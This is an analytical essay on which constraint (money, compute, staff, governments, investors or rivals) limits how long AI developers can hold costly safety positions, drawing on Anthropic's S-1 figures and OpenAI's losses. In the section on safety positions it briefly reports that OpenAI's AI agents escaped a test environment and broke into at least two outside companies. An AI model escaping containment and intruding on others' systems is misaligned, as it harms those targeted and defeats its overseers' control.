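# Which constraint most limits how long an AI developer can hold a safety position under competition

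## What it means for a constraint to bind an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and capital. Sometimes one of them accepts a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety, such as by delaying a model or turning away a customer. Some of these choices don't last, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about why.

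Many commentators expected investors to be the constraint that binds a publicly traded AI developer. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic's $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) raised the possibility that investors' demands would conflict with safety, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported the same worry among critics of the listing. But eleven days after its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and the share price rose about 7% at the opening, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

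Investors may be more patient than the critics thought, or six weeks may be too short to test their patience. The price may also have moved because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. One morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed a harder test: whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

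### Safety positions and the companies that take them

A safety position is a choice that a developer makes for safety reasons and that requires it to give up revenue, time or support. A company that holds back a model because the model does not work yet is not taking a safety position, since it gives up nothing.

Delaying a model is the most visible kind of safety position. Anthropic delayed training and also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI stopped a training run in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. This is a less clear example than Anthropic's delay because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma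 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted his company's decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

A developer can also refuse a use or a customer, for example by declining to let an army use its model to choose targets. It loses the contract, and it may lose more if the customer is powerful. The US government can respond with a supply-chain-risk designation, which restricts the use of a company's products in defence work.

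Spending on safeguards is less visible to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Spending also includes staff time. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if a developer later moved such staff back.

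Finally, a developer can promise in advance to stop. Such promises often take an "if-then" form: if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company will not train or release it without specified protections. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures remain voluntary. A developer has to give up little to keep such a promise until the condition is met, so years of keeping it may not show that the developer would stop. It also matters who judges whether the condition is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, a condition that only Anthropic can declare met.

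The developers differ most in where their money comes from. Advertising profits largely pay for AI development at Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and at Meta, which trains its models in-house. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors and growing sales of their models. Microsoft is among OpenAI's largest backers, and Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's. Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document for a US initial public offering, in October 2026, and then raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion privately, according to NPR. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of its board. Elon Musk's xAI joined the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. Among smaller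 developers, Mistral in France has drawn on venture capital, while DeepSeek in China grew out of a hedge fund.

### The candidate limits

The binding constraint on a safety position is the limit that ends it first, so that easing this limit would let the position last longer. There are five usual candidates:

- money, because the developer loses sales while its bills continue;
- compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models, which safety work and paying customers both need;
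- staff, who may leave because they find the position too strict, or because they find it too weak;
- governments, which can cancel contracts, impose penalties or press a company to go faster;
- investors, who can sell their shares, refuse new money or replace the management.

Many people in the industry would rank rivals' progress above all five. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

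The dilemma takes this form only if slowing down alone would ruin a developer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If the company's account of itself is accurate, a developer can fall behind to some extent and recover, and the useful question is how far behind it can fall before it can't.

### Slack, drain and endurance

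Slack is how much of a resource, or of someone's support, a developer can lose before it must change course. This is usually much less than the total it has. For example, a company with $20 billion in the bank may have promised most of it to compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing power, often whether or not the company uses it.

A safety position uses up slack at some rate, and it lasts until the first kind of slack is gone:

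T = min(S₁/d₁, S₂/d₂, S₃/d₃, …)

T is how long the position lasts, each S is the slack in one constraint, and each d is how much of that slack the position uses per month. The invented figures below describe a developer that has decided to delay its next model.

| Constraint | Slack | Monthly drain from the delay | Months until slack is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2 billion of $20 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion | 20 |
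| Senior researchers | 100 of 400 (25%) | 20 | 5 |
| Share price | 40 points of 100 (40%) | 4 points | 10 |

Cash is the scarcest of the three, since the developer can spare only a tenth of it, yet it would run out last. The delay ends after five months because researchers leave quickly, even though the company could spare a larger share of them at the start.

The shadow price of a constraint is how much longer the position would last if the developer had one more unit of slack in it. Another $1 billion of cash would not lengthen this delay, so the shadow price of cash is zero. If the company could spare twenty more researchers, the delay would last a month longer, so the shadow price of one researcher is a twentieth of a month. But once it can spare 200 researchers, spare staff and shareholder support both run out in the tenth month, and extra researchers add nothing. Using up slack more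 slowly works as well as adding it, so if better pay halved resignations, the delay would also last ten months.

Runway, by contrast, is the time until all the cash runs out, or cash divided by net spending per month. If the invented company normally spends $0.5 billion a month more than it earns, its runway is 40 months, and the delay shortens this to about 33. But the company will drop the delay after 20 months at the latest, when it has used up its $2 billion of slack and still has $8 billion in the bank. A long runway is therefore a poor guide to how long a company will hold a position.

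The rule is a simplification, because drains are rarely steady and they affect one another. A falling share price, for example, makes employees' shares worth less, which may hasten resignations. A rival can change the drains even faster. If a competitor releases a better model at the end of the third month and customers begin to leave, the delay might then cost $1 billion a month. At that rate, the remaining $1.7 billion of slack lasts another 1.7 months. Cash then runs out after 4.7 months, just before staffing fails, and an observer would probably report that the company ran short of money.

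Those who think rivals matter most can reply that this is the normal case, because competitors' progress determines how quickly a developer's other resources run out. A developer might also refuse to lose its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its best model. If it had a four-month lead that shrank by one month for each month of delay, it would end the delay after four months, however much money it had left.

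### Four signs that a constraint binds

Outsiders seldom know how much slack a developer has, and they know even less about what uses it up. Economists who advise poor countries have a similar difficulty, because many things are wrong at once and they can rarely tell from the data which one is holding back growth.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments should stop working through long lists of reforms and look for the most binding constraint. They expressed the effect of a distortion j, such as a tax or a market failure, on average welfare u as follows:

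du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂τⱼ

The size of the distortion is τⱼ, and λⱼ is its shadow price, the direct gain from reducing it slightly. When a constraint does not bind, λ is zero. The sum covers side effects. Each gᵢ is the gap between what activity i is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out, and a reform in one place can widen such gaps elsewhere. Because the side effects are so hard to predict, the three economists advised choosing the reform whose direct gain looks largest, which may not be the one that targets the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a very high tax on foreign borrowing might do almost nothing for a country whose firms do not want to invest.

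Both points apply to AI developers. The most obvious shortage may not be the one that matters, and easing one constraint can tighten another. For example, a stock market listing brings in cash but also shareholders who may be less patient than the earlier ones.

To find the binding constraint, the three economists proposed a decision tree. An analyst first asks which of three problems most holds back growth: low returns on investment, investors' inability to keep those returns, or costly finance. The analyst then looks for the cause of that problem. The economists discussed what kinds of evidence would help at each branch but did not specify exactly how to choose between rival explanations. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) took up that question, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists the four signs that came out of the 2008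 work.

A binding constraint should have a high shadow price. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, give the example of Panama, where foreign workers in 2010 earned 47% more than comparable Panamanians, a sign that employers badly needed their skills. For an AI developer, the equivalents are retention bonuses, the price of chips at short notice and the terms investors set for funding. These prices show what limits the business as a whole, but a safety position may strain a different constraint.

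Easing a binding constraint should also change behaviour. Ghana and Thailand both greatly expanded schooling after the 1960s, but incomes rose sharply only in Thailand, so lack of schooling was probably not Ghana's binding constraint. Santos and Hani add that Japanese companies were investing heavily in Thailand at the same time, which makes the comparison less clear. Anthropic's delay is similarly hard to interpret. It followed a record fundraising, as we would expect if money had been the constraint, but Ortutay notes that Amodei had already called for an industry slowdown in September.

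Another sign that a constraint binds is that people work hard to get around it. If investors are the limit, we would expect founders to look for ways to shield the board from shareholders. If rivals are the limit, we would expect developers to ask for rules that slow everyone, and several now do. Altman said OpenAI helped with the wording of the employees' petition, and Amodei has proposed legislation to govern the pace of development. But a leading company would gain from such rules even if rivals were not its main limit, so these requests are weaker evidence than they seem. Efforts to get around a problem can also be misleading evidence in development economics. In Ecuador, about 74% of firms offered formal training in 2017, yet fewer than 5% called poorly educated workers a major obstacle.

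The last sign that a constraint binds is that those who need the scarce resource least do best. Economists call this the camels and hippos test, because a desert with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water. If investors' patience is the binding constraint, Google DeepMind and Meta should hold safety positions longest, because they depend least on raising new money for AI. If they don't, investors' patience is probably not the binding constraint.

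Lippolis reports the objection that the method identifies the current constraint but cannot predict the next one, which is a serious gap when a delay might last a year. The economist Avinash Dixit pointed out that diagnosis requires background knowledge of how often each cause produces each symptom. Nobody has this knowledge for AI developers, because there are few companies and only a few years of history. There are much longer records for currency pegs, cartels and firms short of cash, but they involve different kinds of promise.

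### Endings, deterrents and excuses

A constraint can matter a great deal without ever ending a safety position, because it can deter developers from taking one. A developer that expects to hold a position for only three months, but needs six to finish the safety work, may never begin. The petition's signatories were describing this kind of deterrence when they said that no company could slow down alone. Deterrence leaves little evidence. If developers drop cautious plans before announcing them because they fear shareholders, a list of abandoned positions will understate the effect of shareholder pressure.

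The reason a company gives for abandoning a position may also differ from the real one. Rivals make a convenient excuse, since outsiders can seldom check how close a competitor has come. Some evidence can help to separate a cause from an excuse:

- whether the constraint tightened before the company changed course;
- whether other developers under the same pressure held firm;
- whether the company returned to its position once the pressure eased;
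- whether it had named the condition in advance.

Some safety positions end because they have served their purpose. Anthropic said it could extend its delay if its progress on safety and security did not satisfy it by January 2027. A constraint will have ended the delay if Anthropic resumes training while still dissatisfied, but not if it resumes because it is satisfied. Outsiders will have to judge which happened largely from Anthropic's own account and from whatever the independent evaluators now working with the company can report.

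## The case that money runs out first

A developer that delays a model must still pay its staff and most of its computing bills. The model earns nothing until it is released, and by then a rival may be selling a better one. People who think money is the binding constraint expect a safety position to last only as long as the company can pay these costs without the model's revenue.

The gap between costs and revenue tends to widen with each generation of models. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. Unless revenue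 rises as fast as costs, a company that could afford a six-month delay one year may not be able to afford it the next.

Companies also differ in how much they can lose. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, while OpenAI depends on new investment. If they all keep racing, the company with the least money has to give way first, even if its managers care most about safety.

### The long purse

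In what economists call the long purse argument, a rich company sells below cost until a poorer one runs out of money. Lester Telser examined the argument in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966). The company that can cover its losses for longer wins. For example, a developer with $60 billion that loses $3 billion a month in a price war lasts 20 months. A competitor with $200 billion lasts 40 months, even if it loses $5 billion a month because it serves more customers. The smaller developer can work this out in advance, so it may give up long before the twentieth month.

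A safety delay makes the smaller company run out of money sooner. If the company loses another $2 billion a month because it has no new model to sell, its money lasts 12 months instead of 20. The rival can do this damage without intending to, by releasing models on its usual schedule and cutting prices as its own costs fall.

There is a slight sign of this pressure in Anthropic's accounts. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. But the reduction was less than 4% of third-quarter revenue.

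Telser doubted that price wars of this kind would be common, because both companies would usually lose less by merging or reaching an agreement. The poorer company might also borrow enough to survive, if lenders expected it to be profitable afterwards. So the long purse argument holds only if lenders have a reason to refuse.

### Why investors might refuse

In Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein's model, from *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990), investors cannot verify how much a company has earned, so they have to rely on what its managers report.

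Suppose a developer needs $10 billion a year to operate. A good year brings in $40 billion and a bad year $8 billion, and one year in four is bad. If investors fund only one year, the managers can always report a bad year and pay back at most $8 billion, so nobody would invest $10 billion. Investors therefore agree to fund a second year only if the managers make the larger payment that a good first year allows.

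This threat gives the managers a reason to pay, but it also gives a rival a reason to cause a bad year. An attack, such as a deep price cut, is worth its cost to the rival when:

(μ − θ)(β₂ − β₁)G > c

Here θ is the normal chance of a bad year, and μ is the chance of a bad year if the rival attacks. The chance that investors fund a second year is β₂ after a good first year and β₁ after a bad one. G is what the rival gains if the developer closes, and c is the cost of the attack.

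If the attack raises the chance of a bad year from 25% to 50%, and the rival would gain $20 billion from the developer's closure, the attack is worth up to $5 billion to the rival. If investors promise a 50% chance of more money after a bad year, that value falls to $2.5 billion, and a rival that would have to spend $4 billion on the attack would not attack. But the promise also gives managers less reason to pay investors what the company earned, because they expect more money anyway.

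A safety delay can produce a bad year even if no rival attacks. Outsiders find it hard to tell a company that is waiting for safety reasons from one whose model does not work, so investors who stop funding after poor results will cut off some cautious companies along with the failing ones. Rivals also have most to gain from a price cut during a delay, when the developer's results are already close to the point where investors would withdraw. A developer can protect itself by raising the money before the delay begins, or by finding investors who will commit to fund it through a bad year.

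One of Anthropic's sources of finance has terms of the kind that Bolton and Scharfstein described. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but can defer some of this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google also trains competing models. In a long delay, Anthropic might therefore lose access to a rival's money just as its own sales were falling. However, Anthropic said it had exceeded the targets in the past, and by late 2026 it had enough cash that it could probably manage without this source.

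### Anthropic's cash and its bills

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and had about $131 billion on hand when it filed. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors' money in five years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower figure of $122 billion for cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (Eastmoney, 2026) reports a balance of $131.9 billion on September 30, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit.

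The business also brought in slightly more cash than it spent. According to Tully, operations produced $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which left about $3.45 billion after capital spending.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the $104 billion net loss that Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports for Anthropic in the first nine months of the year. However, most of that loss was not cash spending. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and when the company's value rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as an expense. Changes in the value of these notes and similar instruments made up $21.9 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

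Anthropic's operating loss is a better guide. It was $567 million in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.956 billion according to the company's amended S-1. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

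The listing then roughly doubled Anthropic's cash. The underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the offering from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold some of their shares received the rest. Anthropic (2026) announced that private buyers paid another $26.0 billion. These amounts are before fees.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. In October, Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. By November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. The payment schedule below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), with the later amounts calculated by subtraction.

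| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion |

Anthropic can be rich and heavily committed at the same time because investors have already handed over their money, while less than 8% of the commitments falls due in the first year. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays only as suppliers build and deliver the capacity. It may never pay some of the total, because about $213.8 billion relates to arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. But Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that are excluded from the total because they have no fixed price.

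Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which is less than two months' revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales.

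Fixed costs helped Anthropic while it was growing. Zinner calculates that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of revenue a year later, because sales rose much faster than the bills. If customers leave during a delay, however, most of the bills remain, so nearly every dollar of lost revenue comes out of cash.

The third quarter gives some evidence of whether customers would leave. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' then. Revenue still grew by 47%, after growing by 144% in the previous quarter. So a weaker position slowed growth but did not reduce sales. However, the whole market was expanding quickly, and Anthropic was still releasing models.

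### How long the cash would last

These figures are enough for a rough calculation of Anthropic's runway, starting on October 1, 2026. It uses the following assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $249.5 billion, which is its September balance plus the proceeds of the listing and private sale.
- It pays every commitment on the schedule, in equal monthly amounts within each period, and buys no other compute.
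- All its other spending comes to $20 billion a year. In the second quarter, costs other than compute and stock-based pay were about $3.8 billion, or $15 billion a year, and the higher figure allows for hiring.
- It raises no new money, uses no credit, earns no interest and pays no tax.

Total spending is then $90.7 billion in the first year and $11.4 billion a month from October 2027.

In the flat-revenue case, Anthropic keeps earning $5.65 billion a month, as it did in the third quarter. In the falling-revenue case, monthly sales drop by half in equal steps over a 12-month delay and never recover. The table adds an extreme case in which every customer leaves on the first day.

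| Revenue | First-year revenue | Cash after 12 months | Monthly shortfall after that | Cash runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $67.8 billion | $226.6 billion | $5.8 billion until the end of 2030 | Does not run out (low point of about $1 billion after 51 months) |
| Falls by half in a year | $49.5 billion | $208.3 billion | $8.6 billion | 36 months |
| None | $0 | $158.8 billion | $11.4 billion | 26 months |

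In the flat case, the cash only just lasts until the end of 2030. Scheduled payments then fall to about $2.5 billion a month, which Anthropic could cover from its sales, although it would probably have signed new contracts by then.

Anthropic's directors would act well before the cash ran out. If they insisted on keeping enough to cover a year's shortfall, they would have to change course after 24 months in the falling case, still much longer than the six weeks Anthropic first announced. A six-month delay in the falling case would cost about $5 billion in sales, or 2% of the starting cash.

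The result depends heavily on which contracts Anthropic could get out of. If it cancelled $100 billion of the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, its cash in the falling case would last about 46 months instead of 36. If it had to pay for much of the capacity not included in the $900.9 billion, the cash would run out sooner.

Defenders of the money view can fairly object to the starting point, because Anthropic signed these contracts expecting its revenue to grow. From October 2027 it would need about $137 billion a year to cover its spending, twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks it will need hundreds of billions a year to recoup its spending commitments. If revenue would otherwise have doubled over the year in equal monthly steps, a delay that kept it flat would cost Anthropic about $37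 billion in that year alone, even if no customers left.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check the forecasts. If this account is accurate, Anthropic can afford some delay that slows its growth, but a bad market could use up the same financial margin.

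### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI has much less financial room. It is a private company, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and investors. It lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay, on revenue of about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Excluding some of the costs in that figure, the loss was about $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

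OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but it now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In a July presentation, it projected that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in. It also has about $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Anthropic has $451.6 billion of commitments over roughly the same period, and more revenue to pay for them.

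OpenAI's forecast for 2027 also assumes that revenue will triple, from $35 billion to $105 billion. If a delay meant revenue only doubled, and costs stayed the same, the company would burn $75 billion that year instead of $40 billion. It would have to raise the extra $35 billion from investors who had just seen it miss its forecast.

Those investors are already hesitating. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion and had given investors more time. At its 2026 rate of spending, $20 billion would last a little over five months. OpenAI stopped a training run in the summer while it was losing more than $3 billion a month, so heavy losses don't rule out a short pause. But a security incident forced that decision, so it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI could have afforded to wait.

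A developer with no customers loses no revenue when it delays a release, so the delay doesn't make it use up cash any faster. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded in 2024, said at the start that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion and had no product on sale. At an assumed $50 million a month, $3 billion would last five years. But if the company spent as much on compute as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, which Tully puts at $5.6 billion, the money would last about seven weeks.

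A small developer can afford to wait for as long as it stays small. But it depends entirely on investors, who have no sales figures to judge it by. If they lose confidence, it has no income to fall back on.

### Easy money and sudden stops

Leading developers have raised money so easily that it may seem unlikely to limit any of them. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and nearly twice as much in November. Xinhua reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, even though technology shares had recently fallen. Investors' eagerness to supply money on good terms suggests that a lack of money did little to constrain Anthropic.

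But OpenAI was struggling to raise a sixth as much in the same few weeks. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a lower valuation than it wanted. Investors had reason to be wary, because in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Access to money evidently varies widely between frontier developers.

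Money could also become scarce for all AI developers at once. In Xinhua's report on Anthropic's listing, Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading company OANDA, said a lasting fall in the company's share price could make investors reassess the value of AI companies in general. By early December Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to Dina. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to borrow to pay for their growth, so they would also suffer if lenders became more cautious.

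Some investors in AI developers depend on the same demand for AI as the developers. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. If demand for AI fell, these companies would earn less from developers and have less to invest in them. Some of the developers' customers are start-ups that also spend investors' money, so the developers' sales and funding could fall together.

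If funding stopped, the effect on a developer's safety position would depend on whether investors had already paid. Anthropic's new shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but cannot ask the company for their $117.6 billion back. OpenAI would have to defend a delay to investors who had not yet paid.

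## The case that computing power is the limit

A developer with plenty of cash may still be unable to get the computing power it wants, because money can only do so much to speed up making chips, building data centres and connecting them to enough electricity. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, distinguishes between capacity that Anthropic has under contract and capacity that has permits and power. If data centres open late, Rolfes says, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps costlier computing power elsewhere.

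People who think computing power is the main limit argue that developers have to ration it. A chip that is running a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve a paying customer at the same time. Managers who need chips for that other work will object, and their case gets stronger as demand grows. If this is right, developers give up safety work gradually, in internal budget meetings, long before they run out of money.

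Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But companies list every serious risk in these filings, so the warning doesn't show that compute is scarcer than anything else.

### Training, customers and safety research

Developers use compute in three main ways. They train new models, which includes running many experiments before a large training run. They run finished models for customers, which is called inference. They also do safety research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or using one model to monitor another.

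Judging from its accounts, Anthropic spends roughly a fifth to a quarter of its computing budget on serving customers. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, which would make the customer share about a fifth. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zinner's calculation that all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about 55% of its revenue, or roughly $9 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the total, in which case the customer share would be about a quarter. Outsiders don't know how much of the rest goes to safety research.

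The example below shows what it might cost to move 10% of a developer's compute to safety. It uses Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026, when compute cost $9.863 billion and revenue was $16.956 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The starting split of compute and the 50% premium for new chips are assumptions. The example also assumes that sales and training speed change in proportion to the compute available for each.

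| Where the extra compute comes from | Customers | Training | Safety | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 | 70 | 5 | None |
| Training | 25 | 60 | 15 | A six-month training run takes seven months |
| Customers | 15 | 70 | 15 | $6.8 billion of revenue a quarter |
| Both, in proportion | 22.4 | 62.6 | 15 | $1.8 billion of revenue a quarter, and a six-month run takes 6.7 months |
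| New chips at 50% above the average price | 25 | 70 | 15 | $1.5 billion a quarter |

Chips that cost about $1 billion bring in $6.8 billion, but the developer would lose less than that by taking the compute from customers. If every extra chip earned that much, the developer would already have moved more of them from training to customers. In practice, it could drop its least profitable customers first, or slow its training by a month.

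Buying new chips would cost $1.5 billion a quarter, less than 1% of the cash Anthropic had after its listing. So if suppliers have spare chips, a rich developer can fix a compute shortage with a fairly small share of its money. Compute is a separate limit from money only when nobody will sell the developer more of it in time.

Moving staff to safety work needs relatively little compute. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If each of 100 staff used $7,000 a day for 250 working days, the cost would be $175 million a year, less than half of 1% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate. This estimate leaves out the training runs that larger safety experiments need.

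### Evidence of scarcity in 2026

Anthropic signed several very large supply contracts in 2026. Kahn puts its pledges to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft alone at $389.9 billion or more. The table gives the terms of some of the main deals, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (Tech Times, 2026) and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

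| Deal | Capacity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts, including Amazon's own Trainium chips | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| SpaceX, May 2026 | About 325,000 Nvidia chips at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029; after three months, either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom, June 2026 | More than 1 gigawatt | Lenders provide about $35 billion, and Anthropic leases the equipment |
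| SpaceX, as amended by October 2026 | More capacity, with full delivery expected in December | Up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month, into 2029; 90 days' notice possible only after January and March 2027 |

The June deal shows how developers get chips without paying for them all at once. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the lenders rely on Anthropic's payments for repayment. This is probably the deal Smalera described a week earlier as a $36 billion purchase of Google's chips. Broadcom agreed to cover some of the senior lenders' losses if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

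The SpaceX deal is stranger because SpaceX also owns xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Anthropic first rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed the price in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), and Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Within months, Anthropic had agreed to pay two and a half times the original monthly price.

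Anthropic apparently wanted the chips for its customers. Techopedia quotes Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, saying the company would soon be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". The technology blog devtake says Anthropic used the new capacity to double the usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code. The blog dates the increase to the first quarter, before Anthropic announced the deal, so it may have some details wrong. But if the account is broadly right, Anthropic had been turning away usage that people wanted.

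Even Google, which designs its own chips, rents computing power from SpaceX, as 龙 reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (*Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*).

Some of the computing capacity that developers have ordered may never arrive. Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that some suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building.

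Other evidence suggests Anthropic was less short of compute by the third quarter. Its spending on compute rose by 77% from the previous quarter, much faster than its revenue. It also lowered some prices, which a company with more customers than it can serve would rarely do. Part of the increase in spending came from higher prices for short-term compute, and some of the new chips may have gone to research. Still, weak demand may have held back its sales that quarter more than a lack of chips did.

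### Suppliers that are also competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, but they also compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. Forlini reported Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. They would have the most reason to keep chips for themselves when chips were scarce.

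Amazon, like Google, has tied some of its funding to Anthropic's results. It invested $5 billion as part of the April agreement and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Smalera. But such investors have little formal say over a delay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold shares that carry no votes, except where the law requires them.

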